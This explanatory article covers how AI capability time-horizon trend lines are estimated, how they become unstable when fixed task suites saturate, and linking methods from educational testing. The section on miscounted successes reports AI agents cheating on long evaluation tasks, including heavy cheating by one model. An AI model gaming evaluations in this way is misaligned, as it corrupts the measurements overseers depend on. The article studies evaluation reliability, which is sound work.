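# Stability of AI capability trend lines when fixed task suites saturate

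## How a capability trend line is built from a fixed set of tasks

A capability trend line is an estimate of how fast AI models are improving. Evaluators test successive models on the same tasks, turn each model's results into a number, plot the numbers against the models' release dates and fit a line. People then extend the line to guess when AI systems will be able to do work they can't do yet. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* that many leading AI developers have also committed to using measurements of their models' capabilities to choose safeguards.

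The best-known trend line comes from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California. METR finds out how long each task takes a skilled person, which is the task's *human time*. It then expresses a model's ability as a *time horizon*, the human time at which the model's predicted chance of success falls to 50%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's data, puts GPT-4's time horizon at about four minutes.

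### Why evaluators keep the tasks fixed

A task suite is a fixed set of tasks, with scoring rules, on which evaluators test successive models. If an old model solves 40% of one suite and a new model solves 60% of another, the new model may be better or its tasks may have been easier, and evaluators cannot tell which from the scores alone. If both models attempt the same tasks under the same rules, easier tasks cannot explain a difference in their scores, though chance variation between runs still can.

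A fixed set of tasks can measure only a limited range of capability. Tasks that every model fails or every model passes don't help rank the models. Once the best models solve nearly everything, the suite has reached *saturation*, or hit the ceiling, and a new model may be far better than its predecessor even though both score 98%.

METR's suite of March 2025 had this problem at both ends, because it combined three sets of tasks of very different difficulty. SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) consists of 66 single-step questions that take a person between one and thirty seconds, such as picking out which of four files is most likely to contain a password. HCAST, the largest set, supplied 97 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, with human times from one minute to about thirty hours. RE-Bench has seven open-ended problems in machine learning research,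 each meant to occupy an expert for eight hours. Kwa and colleagues give the average success rates on each:

| Model | SWAA | HCAST | RE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 65% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 95% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 98% | 23% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | 99% | 46% | 11% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 58% | 4% |
| o3 | – | 65% | 40% |

SWAA separates GPT-3 from GPT-3.5 very well, but every model from GPT-4 onwards with a SWAA score got 97% or more, so the set no longer helps to tell models apart. Nearly every model before o3 scored close to zero on RE-Bench. The measured differences between models from 2023 to 2025 therefore come almost entirely from HCAST. A suite with a wider range of difficulty stays useful for longer, but only until models can solve its hardest tasks.

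### Timing people, then running models

In HCAST, looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes a human about a minute. Finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Writing a script that converts data from one format to another, with only example files to show the rules, takes 56 minutes. One of the eight-hour tasks is to speed up a program for testing trading strategies by writing custom code for a graphics processor.

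To get these human times, METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average. They worked in the same software environment as the AI models, with the same instructions. METR recorded their screens to prevent cheating and paid bonuses for succeeding and for beating other people's times. Of 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench, 286 succeeded. METR discards the failures and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which is the *n*th root of the product of *n* times. If one person needs 30 minutes and another needs two hours, the task's human time is one hour, whereas the ordinary average would be an hour and a quarter. Working times vary by multiples, so one slow person can raise an ordinary average a lot, and METR found that the geometric mean predicted the models' success better. Thomas Kwa, writing later for METR, estimated that ordinary averages would have lengthened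 the times by about 25%. Kwa thought applying one convention throughout mattered more than picking the perfect one.

METR handled RE-Bench and SWAA differently. People had eight hours to score as high as they could on each RE-Bench task, so METR counts each task as eight hours long and sets the pass mark at the average score of people who spent seven to nine hours. For SWAA, METR's staff answered in a web app that stopped the clock when they chose an answer, because the usual set-up adds several seconds of overhead, which is too much when a question takes two seconds.

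When METR has no usable human time for a task, it uses an expert's estimate instead. It did this for 21 HCAST tasks in the original paper. According to Nguyen and Fithian, it also did so for 29% of the 228 tasks in the suite it adopted in January 2026.

Each model works through a scaffold, software that lets it run commands, read the output and try again until it submits an answer or uses up its budget. METR ran each model about eight times on each task for the 2025 paper and later switched to six runs, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where it posts new results. METR counts every run as a pass or a fail. On tasks with a graded score, it sets the pass mark at roughly human performance and gives no credit for partial progress below that. This matters most on the hardest tasks, where a model may make substantial progress without passing.

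This method works only if human time is related to how hard AI models find a task, and on these tasks the two are strongly related. Kwa and colleagues found a correlation of 0.91 between the logarithm of a task's human time and the models' average success on it, with success falling as the time grows. The average correlation between two models' results was lower, at 0.73.

### From passes and failures to a horizon

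For each model separately, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. In Nguyen and Fithian's notation it is

$$\log\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right) = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

where *t* is the human time in minutes and *p* the probability that the model succeeds. The left-hand side is the log-odds of success. The number α is the log-odds on a one-minute task, because log₂ 1 = 0, and β is the amount by which the log-odds fall each time the task gets twice as long. The fitting procedure picks the α and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable.

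Many tasks come in families, such as making 3×3 and 5×5 crosswords, and a model that can do one can often do the others. METR therefore starts by weighting each task in a family of *n* by 1/√n, so ten crossword tasks together count for about as much as three unrelated ones.

The 50% horizon follows directly. At *p* = ½ the odds are even and their logarithm is zero, so log₂ t = α/β and

$$t_{50} = 2^{\alpha/\beta}$$

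For any other success rate *q*, subtract log(*q*/(1−*q*)) from α before dividing.

A model with α = 4.2 and β = 0.6 has log-odds of 4.2 on a one-minute task, a success rate of 98.5%. Each doubling of the time a human needs lowers the log-odds by 0.6. They reach zero after seven doublings, so the 50% horizon is 2⁷ = 128 minutes. An 80% success rate corresponds to log-odds of log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.386. The model reaches that level after (4.2 − 1.386)/0.6, or about 4.69, doublings, so its 80% horizon is 2^4.69, or about 26 minutes. The same curve gives the model roughly a one-in-four chance on an eight-hour task, so it can sometimes complete tasks much longer than its 50% horizon.

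The ratio between the two horizons depends only on β. A second model with α = 8.4 and β = 1.2 has the same 50% horizon of 128 minutes, but its curve is steeper and its 80% horizon is about 57 minutes. In the 2025 paper, the 80% horizons were typically about a fifth as long as the 50% horizons. They are a less independent check than they appear to be, because α and β determine the whole curve. Kwa points out that if a model gets better at very long tasks and nothing else changes, the fitted curve becomes shallower and the model's 80% horizon can fall.

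The method borrows from item response theory, the statistics behind standardised exams. Exam statisticians usually estimate the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the candidates together, based on which candidates answered which questions correctly. METR instead measures a task's difficulty by how long people take to complete it. A model's horizon therefore does not depend on which other models METR tested, and it is expressed in time, a unit people already understand. The Epoch Capabilities Index, the main alternative, lacks such a unit because it combines many benchmarks.

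### From horizons to a doubling time

METR plots the logarithm of each model's horizon against the day the developer announced the model, and fits a straight line by ordinary least squares. A straight line on a logarithmic axis means growth by a constant factor, so the slope can be converted into a *doubling time*, the time it takes the horizon of the best models to double. With horizons in log₂ minutes and dates in days, the doubling time in days is one divided by the slope. For example, if a model with a four-minute horizon came out 1,060 days before the 128-minute model above, the horizon doubled five times, or once every 212 days.

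Release dates play no part in estimating any model's horizon. Nguyen and Fithian, who dispute much of how METR estimates the individual points, stress this and note that the exponential growth is an empirical finding. Drawing a straight line through the points is a further choice, though it was an easy one at the time. Kwa and colleagues also tried linear growth and a hyperbolic curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date, but both fitted badly, while the exponential accounted for at least 96% of the variation in log horizon.

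### How METR makes the confidence intervals

METR's confidence intervals estimate how much the result might have differed with another draw of similar tasks. They are calculated with a three-level bootstrap. A program samples task families from the suite at random, with replacement, so some families appear more than once and others drop out. It samples tasks within each family and runs within each task in the same way, then refits the curve. After 10,000 repetitions, the confidence interval is the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

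The levels are there because the data contain much less independent evidence than you would expect from the number of runs. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if repeated runs were separate tosses of a weighted coin, about 60% of the sets of runs by one model on one task would be unanimous, either all passes or all failures. The actual share is 83%, so a sixth run on the same task mostly repeats what the first five showed.

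The resulting intervals are wide. Kwa says a factor of about two in each direction is normal, and more for models near the top of the suite. Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. With intervals this wide, it makes little sense to rank two models whose horizons differ by 10 or 20%.

The slope is more reliable because measurement errors are largely shared across models. If the suite contains unusually easy one-hour tasks, every model that reaches that range gets too long a horizon, which raises the line but changes its steepness much less. This holds only if the points come from the same tasks and the errors are spread fairly evenly over short and long tasks. An error confined to the longest tasks would move only the newest models' points and tilt the line.

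The bootstrap also treats the human times as exact, an omission METR (2026) acknowledged in a March note on its modelling assumptions. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in those times through the whole calculation. Doubling times changed by less than 10%, but individual horizons were much less robust.

### What a time horizon does not measure

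A two-hour horizon refers to the time a person would need for a task, not the time a model spends working on its own. METR reports that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Combining separate small tasks does not make a longer one. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each solve one at the same time.

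A 50% time horizon of two hours could mean that a model always solves half of the two-hour tasks and never the other half, or that it has an even chance on each. METR's data fall between these two cases. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take humans between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

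A horizon also doesn't measure the share of jobs, or even of working hours, that AI could take over. METR's tasks are self-contained and can be scored by a program, while most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can check. METR's task times come from people who start without prior context, as a new hire or freelancer would. Kwa and colleagues tested how much this matters on a handful of real issues from METR's own code, and outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. One fix took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81. The models' success rates were in line with the contractors' times, so an eight-hour horizon may correspond to far less than a day's work for someone who knows the project. The sample was tiny, but a gap that large is hard to attribute to chance. Some work is also worth handing over only at a success rate of 98% or more,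 and readers can infer very little about such work from a 50% horizon.

### The March 2025 result

Kwa and colleagues applied the method to 13 models released between 2019 and early 2025. GPT-3 failed every task longer than a minute. A late-2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of about nine minutes, o1 reached 39 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original paper, reached 59. The fitted doubling time was 212 days for the 50% horizon, with a 95% interval from 171 to 249 days, and 213 days for the 80% horizon. A later revision of the paper, which added newer models, gives 207 days for the 50% horizon.

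The choice of tasks affected METR's trend line even before it was published. METR first used only HCAST and RE-Bench, with nine models from 2023 and 2024. The time horizon seemed to double about every six months, with very wide error bars, and the 2024 models alone suggested three months. METR then wrote the SWAA questions to measure models back to GPT-2, and the longer series gave a doubling time of seven months. Kwa has argued that the quality of these very short tasks hardly matters, because the slope is similar whether GPT-2's horizon is half a second or three seconds. That seems to slightly understate their effect. The doubling time calculated from only the first and last models is about 170 days if GPT-2's horizon is half a second and about 215 if it is three seconds, although a line fitted to a dozen points shifts less. The paper left open whether progress had sped up in 2024 or the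 recent points were noise.

METR cared more about the slope than about any one horizon because forecasts are much more sensitive to the slope. If the horizon starts at o1's 39 minutes and doubles every 218 days, it reaches 167 hours, a month of human work, about 4.8 years after o1's release. If every horizon is too long by a factor of two, that date is 0.6 years later. If instead the true doubling time is twice as long, the date is 4.8 years later. In the paper, METR projected that the horizon would reach one month between late 2028 and early 2031.

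Within a year, models had nearly saturated the task suite. METR (2026) acknowledged in its February progress report that most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less, but the estimated horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave the estimate's 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours and attributed its width to the near-saturation of the suite. The estimate already used the larger suite that METR (2026) had introduced in January. In May, METR warned on its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, described those capabilities as getting harder to measure.

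## What happens to the estimate when models solve most of the tasks

Fitting a logistic curve requires failures as well as successes. If a model passed every run on every task, METR's estimate of its horizon would have no upper limit, because shifting the curve toward longer tasks would always make the results slightly more probable. Models near saturation fail only a few tasks, so their estimated horizons depend on those failures and on the shape METR assumes for the curve.

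### How a few tasks fix the top of the curve

Runs on easy tasks add very little information to the estimate. In a logistic model, the information that one run gives about the curve's position is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the predicted chance of success. This is 0.25 for a task with a 50% chance of success and about 0.02 for one with a 98% chance, so it takes about a dozen runs on the easier task to get as much information as one run on the harder task. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 98% of its runs on the 82 tasks that take people less than four minutes. These tasks make up more than a third of the suite, but they hardly help determine whether the model's horizon is eight hours or forty.

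Suppose five 16-hour tasks determine the top of the curve, and a model attempts each six times. It passes 15 of the 30 runs, so its 50% horizon is 16 hours. The next model gets the same results, except that it always passes one task the first model always failed, so it passes 21 runs, or 70%. The log-odds of success at 16 hours rise from zero to log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. With β = 0.6, the curve moves right by 0.85/0.6, or about 1.4, doublings of task length. One extra task therefore multiplies the estimated horizon by about 2.7, from 16 hours to 43. With a steeper curve (β = 1.2), the same results would give 26 hours.

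METR fits β separately for each model, which can make the estimate even more sensitive. Suppose the short tasks fix the log-odds of success on a one-minute task at 4.2, so only the slope can change. The extra task then raises the horizon from 16 hours to about 91, a factor of 5.7. If the second model had instead lost a task and passed only 30% of the runs, its horizon would have fallen to about five hours, a factor of 3.2. This asymmetry is why confidence intervals near the ceiling extend further upwards than downwards.

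METR's suite has few long tasks. Cotra, who works at METR, counted 19 software tasks that take people over eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. Long tasks are also more likely than short ones to have human completion times that were guessed rather than measured, so METR knows least about the difficulty of the tasks that matter most for the newest models.

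### Claude Mythos Preview and the 16-hour limit

METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and added the model to its results page on 8 May. It estimated the model's time horizon at "at least 16 hours", with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a reference page that compiles METR's figures, only 5 of the suite's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. When METR added the result, it also posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

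The suite contains no task longer than 30 hours, so METR's upper estimate of 55 hours comes from extending the logistic curve beyond the observed data. The data therefore don't establish 55 hours as an upper limit on the model's ability.

METR's data file contains a point estimate of 17.4 hours for Mythos Preview. Metavert lists it with the other recent models, based on the file as of October 2026. The last column in each half of the table shows the upper end of the interval divided by the lower end.

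| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Ratio | 80% horizon | 95% interval | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 h | 3.3–13.6 h | 4.1 | 66 min | 32–132 min | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 h | 3.1–12.8 h | 4.1 | 54 min | 24–109 min | 4.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 h | 3.9–11.6 h | 3.0 | 90 min | 52–159 min | 3.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 h | 5.3–60.6 h | 11.4 | 70 min | 27–170 min | 6.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | 17.4 h | 8.5–55.1 h | 6.5 | 3.1 h | 1.6–6.7 h | 4.2 |

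For the models with horizons near six hours, the 50% and 80% estimates are about equally precise. For the two models above ten hours, the 50% estimate is much less precise than the 80% estimate, because METR still has a reasonable number of tasks around the 80% horizon. Opus 4.6 has a wider interval than Mythos Preview despite its shorter horizon. Its 50% horizon is ten times its 80% horizon, which implies a slope β of only about 0.4, compared with nearly 0.6 for Mythos Preview. With such a shallow curve, a small error in the success rate produces a large error in hours.

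The two models' 50% intervals overlap almost completely. Mythos Preview is still very probably the better model on these tasks, since the two estimates share much of their error and its 80% horizon is more than twice as long. But METR can't say with any confidence whether it is ahead by a factor of 1.2 or 4, and a trend line depends on the size of that lead.

Nguyen and Fithian treat Mythos Preview as the last point of METR's original plot. METR's results page lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a horizon. The ceiling may not explain every case, since METR says it has limited capacity and doesn't promise to cover every notable release. But METR publishes a horizon only when it is confident in the estimate, and such estimates are hardest to get for the strongest models. If the strongest models are the ones missing, a line through the remaining points will tend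 to understate recent progress.

### Choices that used to make little difference

Near the ceiling, statistical choices also start to affect the results. METR examined several of them in its March 2026 note, beginning with a mistake of its own. Until 3 March, its fitting procedure included a regularization term, a penalty on large values of β that made every curve slightly too flat. Most tasks are shorter than a strong model's horizon, so a flatter curve that still fits those tasks reaches 50% at a longer task length, which makes the estimated horizon too long. For weak models, the penalty made the estimated horizon too short.

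Removing the penalty cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed older ones less. According to Metavert, the horizon for Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours to 12.0. The mistake had made the trend line slightly too steep. Going from GPT-4's four minutes to 14.5 hours takes 7.8 doublings, while going to 12 hours takes 7.5. If GPT-4's figure is unchanged, the correction lengthens the doubling time between the two models by about 4%.

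Failures on very easy tasks also distort the estimate. The logistic curve predicts near-certain success on these tasks, but models occasionally fail them for trivial reasons. A failure where the curve predicts 99.9% success counts ten times as heavily in the fit as one where it predicts 50%, so the fitting procedure flattens the whole curve to give such failures a higher probability. METR tested the effect by changing every result of Opus 4.6 on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. Although the altered record was strictly better, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. A frontier model's reported horizon therefore depends partly on how often it fails tasks that take a person a few minutes.

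METR then refitted the data with eleven other methods. One gives all models the same slope. Another multiplies every predicted success rate by 0.995, so even a trivial task has a small chance of failure. Others use curves with thicker tails, or average the success rates of tasks of similar length instead of fitting a formula. For Opus 4.6, the 50% horizons from these methods differ by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizons by a factor of two. Across recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by as much as 35% and raised the 80% horizon by as much as 100%.

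To compare the methods' predictions, METR repeatedly left out one family of tasks, fitted the curve to the rest and predicted the results on the missing family. The shared slope did best on both of METR's error measures. Nguyen and Fithian confirmed this with their own tests, in which the shared slope beat METR's standard method on 11 of 12 measures. Giving each model its own slope therefore seems to fit much noise. However, several of the remaining methods predicted about equally well, and this kind of test can only compare them on task lengths in the suite, so it can't show which curve is right at 50 hours.

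Removing the public tasks changed the estimate for Opus 4.6 more than many changes of curve did. The instructions and solutions of 34 of the 228 tasks are public, so a developer could in principle have trained a model on them. Without those tasks, most models' 50% horizons moved by 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from the suite's five RE-Bench tasks. On four of them, Claude Opus 4.5 had succeeded in 0, 25, 25 and 50% of its runs, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in 100, 100, 86 and 100%.

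Anthropic told METR that it had not trained Opus 4.6 on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR thinks the gains are real because Opus 4.6 is unusually good at optimisation problems in general. That seems plausible, but it also means that the model's horizon is 12 hours rather than 7 because METR included a few optimisation problems among its long tasks.

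Errors in the human times also matter more at the top of the range. METR estimated that four out of five human attempts come within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and four out of five expert guesses within a factor of four. Errors of that size probably make the longest tasks look longer than they are, because overestimated tasks are more likely to end up among the longest. To estimate the effect, METR added random error to the times, observed how the horizons changed and extrapolated back to no error. On the standard curve, this lowered Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes. With the private tasks only, the
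horizon was 5 hours 20 minutes, almost exactly the lower end of the model's published interval.

METR warns against relying on these numbers and could not rule out that horizons for frontier models should be anywhere from 0 to 60% lower. A cruder check, which counted every task over eight hours as eight hours long, lowered recent models' horizons by only 10 to 15%. For models before Opus 4.5, errors in the human completion times made no substantial difference to the 50% horizon.

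The published horizons are not necessarily too long, even though most of METR's alternatives lower the newest ones. METR did not examine failed human attempts, which its method discards. ErnestScribbler accounted for them and found horizons 28 to 47% longer. People who give up on a task or get it wrong often find it harder than those who finish it, so successful attempts alone may understate how long the task takes.

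METR regards the choice of tasks as a larger source of uncertainty than any of its modelling decisions. About 230 tasks have to cover lengths from one second to more than 20 hours, and they differ in subject and messiness. Whichever kind of task happens to be common at a given length strongly influences the estimates for models whose horizon is near that length. The published intervals allow for this, but resampling a suite that stops at 30 hours can't show how a model would do on a project that takes a person a month.

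### Successes that METR should not have counted

When so few tasks determine the top of the curve, one wrongly credited success can change the estimate a lot. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June found that the agent had cheated in some way in at least 16% of apparently successful runs on tasks over eight hours. METR reviews suspicious runs before publishing a horizon and normally counts cheating as failure.

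The estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR (2026) scored runs in which the model cheated. In its June evaluation, METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had run with the same scaffold. Counting those runs as failures gave a horizon of about 11.3 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Discarding them left no data for several of the most informative long tasks and gave an estimate of 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. The upper bound is more than five years of full-time work.

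None of these rules measures the ability METR wants to estimate. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the run as a failure can understate its ability, while counting it as a success gives the model credit for cheating. With dozens of very long tasks in the suite, the three estimates would probably be closer together, because the honest runs would be enough to fit the curve. METR declined to treat any of the figures as a robust measurement. It judged from OpenAI's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. This is a sensible way to assess a model's risks, but the model can't then be used as evidence that the trend continued, because METR relied on the trend to judge it.

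### Invented benchmarks: the estimate for GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026 another group of researchers reached the ceiling of a different suite, Think Fast, and tried to get past it with hypothetical tasks. They were measuring how difficult a problem OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can solve without first writing out its reasoning, which matters for safety because many monitoring systems rely on reading a model's written reasoning. Think Fast has 37 benchmarks, 31 of them with short answers, and also measures difficulty by how long tasks take humans. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 benchmarks, up from four for the earlier GPT-5.5.

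The fitted curve was almost flat because so many scores were near-perfect. On the short-answer benchmarks, it crossed 50% at 2.5 hours, but the median across bootstrap samples was 7.2 hours, and the bootstrap interval ran from 13 minutes to far beyond the longest task. The researchers had to discard 664 of the 10,000 samples because the curve did not slope downwards.

They then added ten imaginary benchmarks with human times between 2 and 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would score 0% on every one. With these zeros included in the fit, the curve's slope doubled, the estimate fell from 150 minutes to about 19, and the interval narrowed to between 8 minutes and one hour.

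The researchers published a sensitivity analysis that makes it possible to see how much of this comes from the assumption. They varied the number of imaginary benchmarks and the human time of the shortest one. These are the median horizons for some of the combinations, with 95% intervals:

| Imaginary benchmarks added | Shortest takes 1 hour | Shortest takes 4 hours | Shortest takes 32 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
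| One | 1.1 h (8.7 min–219 h) | 1.2 h (9.9 min–219 h) | 1.6 h (11 min–219 h) |
| Three | 37 min (8.7 min–5.2 h) | 43 min (10 min–5.1 h) | 60 min (11 min–5.9 h) |
| Ten | 18 min (7.0–48 min) | 24 min (8.4 min–1.2 h) | 36 min (10 min–1.8 h) |
| Twenty | 13 min (6.1–28 min) | 19 min (7.5–47 min) | 28 min (9.4 min–1.4 h) |

The lower end of the interval is 13 minutes with no imaginary benchmarks and stays between 6 and 11 minutes when they are included, so the real results support a horizon of at least several minutes. The upper end depends almost entirely on the assumed number of imaginary benchmarks, falling from 219 hours to under an hour as that number grows. Nothing in the data determines the number. The researchers chose ten to balance the ten saturated benchmarks, but this rule has no statistical justification.

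The researchers had some grounds for assuming zeros. It would be surprising if a model could do 32 hours' worth of human work without writing down any reasoning. Astra also scored only 15% on short KenKen puzzles and 31% on short sudoku puzzles, so it might well fail longer ones. But a critic pointed out that the zeros are inconsistent with the curve the researchers were fitting, and that Astra's results on the longest real tasks would be compatible with a success rate of 50 or 60% on new tasks of two to four hours. The critic would have concluded only that Astra has no well-defined horizon on this suite, and that if it had one, it would probably be longer than eight minutes.

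The critic's argument is stronger, at least for tasks of a few hours. Assuming failure on a 96-hour task is fairly safe, but the shortest imaginary benchmark in the main estimate was only two hours long. The researchers also estimated the horizon without the saturated benchmarks and got 9.2 minutes. They acknowledged that this is probably too low, since it leaves out the tasks Astra is best at. Their best guess was 15 to 40 minutes.

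Comparing that guess with GPT-5.5's three minutes suggests a very rapid gain, but the three minutes came from real benchmarks alone, so part of the apparent gain may come from the change in measurement method. The raw scores are better evidence that Astra improved. It did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks, and its average score was 19.5 percentage points higher. These scores show progress, but they can't be used to determine how many doublings it amounts to.

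Real benchmarks that models still fail could replace the imaginary ones, although evaluators often have only a poor idea of how difficult the real ones are. The researchers concluded that reliable measurements would need new and longer tasks. METR added such tasks in November 2026, with estimated human times far longer than any in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

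## Ways to keep one scale when the test changes

When evaluators add harder tasks to a suite or replace it, they usually want the new results to continue the old trend line. This requires putting results from both tests on one scale, which specialists in educational testing call *linking*. The two tests must share some tasks, some test-takers, or a unit of difficulty that comes from outside both tests.

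The Rasch model, one of the simplest in item response theory, shows why. Mazzeo and von Davier, in *Review of the Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA) Test Design*, describe its use in PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds. The model is

$$\log\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right) = \theta - b$$

where θ is the test-taker's ability, *b* is the task's difficulty and *p* is the chance of success. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty changes none of the predictions, so the results of one test can't fix where zero lies. Analysts who fit a second test separately will get a different zero. In models that allow some tasks to separate strong and weak test-takers more sharply than others, the size of the unit is arbitrary too. Linking two tests therefore means finding a shift and often a stretch as well.

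### Shared tasks

Testing agencies usually carry some old questions, called *anchor items*, over into the new test. Suppose three anchors have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1 on the old scale, and a separate analysis of the new test gives them difficulties of 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. Subtracting 1.5 from every difficulty and ability on the new scale converts them to the old scale. Analysts can also calibrate the two tests together by fitting all the answers at once, with a single difficulty for each anchor.

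Both procedures assume the anchors are as hard as they used to be. If the third anchor above had come out at 3.5 instead of 2.5, it would have become harder relative to the other two, a change known as *drift*. Analysts would then leave it out of the link or treat it as a new question. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a US government programme that has tracked pupils' reading since 1971, did this in 1994 with three of its 195 long-term reading questions. Edward Haertel, a testing specialist at Stanford, gives the figure in his history of the programme, part of the National Assessment Governing Board's *The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) Long-Term Trend Symposium* (2017).

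This check can only find anchors whose difficulty changes relative to the others. If all the anchors leak and become easier together, the check flags none of them, and the test-takers appear to have improved. Leaks do affect scores. Stedman (2009) notes in *The NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessment* that scores in the 1970s were higher on questions that NAEP had released. Public AI tasks carry the same risk.

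What a question measures can also change over time, even if the question never leaks. One of NAEP's objectives for 17-year-olds in the early 1970s was computation with a slide rule, which would be a very different test of a teenager today. Answer sheets can become unreliable too. In the 2025 long-term assessment, NCES, the federal agency that runs NAEP, found unusually many missing answers because some students had ticked or circled the ovals instead of filling them in.

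Anchors must also represent the whole test. PISA's reading trend after 2000 relied on only 28 of the original 141 questions, while NAEP repeated 70% or more of its blocks of reading and mathematics questions between 2005 and 2007. Mazzeo and von Davier know of no research that establishes how many anchors are enough. They suggest checking whether a trend stays about the same when analysts use a different, equally suitable set of anchors. AI evaluators could apply this check to a revision that keeps some of the old tasks, such as METR's in January 2026. But if most of the shared tasks are short, the anchors provide little evidence about how the suites compare on long tasks.

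### Shared test-takers

Two tests with no tasks in common can still be linked if the same test-takers attempt both. This is hard to arrange in schools, where pupils have limited time and keep learning between tests. It is much easier with AI models, which evaluators can run on as many tasks as their budget allows. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) describes a benchmark in which every model answered every question, so the researchers could calibrate parts of it separately and then adjust the scales until the same models' overall performance matched across the parts. The Epoch Capabilities Index also relies on models that have taken more than one benchmark.

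To put an old test and a new one on the same scale, the tests must measure much the same ability, and evaluators must run enough models on both. If they run only three, and one developer has trained its model heavily on the kind of task in the new test, the new test will look easier than it is. The scale can also lose its link to older results if evaluators stop running old tests on new models and don't run new tests on old ones.

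Links between school tests can change over time. In a comparison reported by CRESST (1994), Robert Linn and Vonda Kiplinger linked US statewide mathematics tests to NAEP using *equipercentile equating*, which treats two scores as equivalent if the same share of a population falls below each. The relationship wasn't stable between 1990 and 1992, and they considered the method good enough only for rough approximations. They expected much better results from tests designed to a common framework.

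### An outside unit

The old and new suites can share a scale without having tasks or models in common if human time is the unit of difficulty. METR's method treats a task from the old suite and a task from the new one as equally difficult if each takes people four hours, even if no model has attempted both.

Human completion time can serve as a common scale only if an hour means the same thing in both suites and at every point on the scale. Evaluators can make the suites inconsistent by hiring more experienced people for the new tasks, or by estimating completion times instead of measuring them as before. If their estimates are 50% too long for every new task, every horizon on the new suite will be 50% too long. If their estimates are correct for one-hour tasks but double the true time for 30-hour tasks, the error will grow with difficulty, which is worse for a trend line.

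Human time can also be an uneven measure of difficulty for AI, even when every measurement is correct. Doubling a task's length from one minute to two may make it much harder for a model, while doubling it from ten hours to twenty may only add more of the same work.

### The reading anomaly of 1986

The best-known failure of a link comes from NAEP, which tests samples of pupils aged 9, 13 and 17. The Educational Testing Service, the company that ran the assessment, reused reading passages and questions from 1984 in the 1986 test. By the usual standard of shared tasks the link looked sound. But according to Mazzeo and von Davier, the company had changed several other things:

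- It had broken up the blocks in which the old questions appeared, so many had new neighbours and a new position.
- The booklets combined reading with mathematics and science, and at age 17 with other subjects too, instead of with writing.
- Pupils had one or two minutes longer for each block, but the blocks contained more questions.
- The ink colour and the length of the printed lines were different, and pupils filled in ovals where they had previously circled an answer.

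The 17-year-olds' average score fell sharply and the 9-year-olds' fell by less, while the 13-year-olds' rose slightly. The falls were far larger than any change since the programme began, and they had supposedly happened in two years. *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988) reported why NAEP officials didn't believe them. Scores in the other subjects looked normal, and neither test publishers nor state officials had seen a similar fall in reading. The officials withheld the results and looked for a cause, even considering whether the explosion of the space shuttle *Challenger* on a day of testing had upset the pupils.

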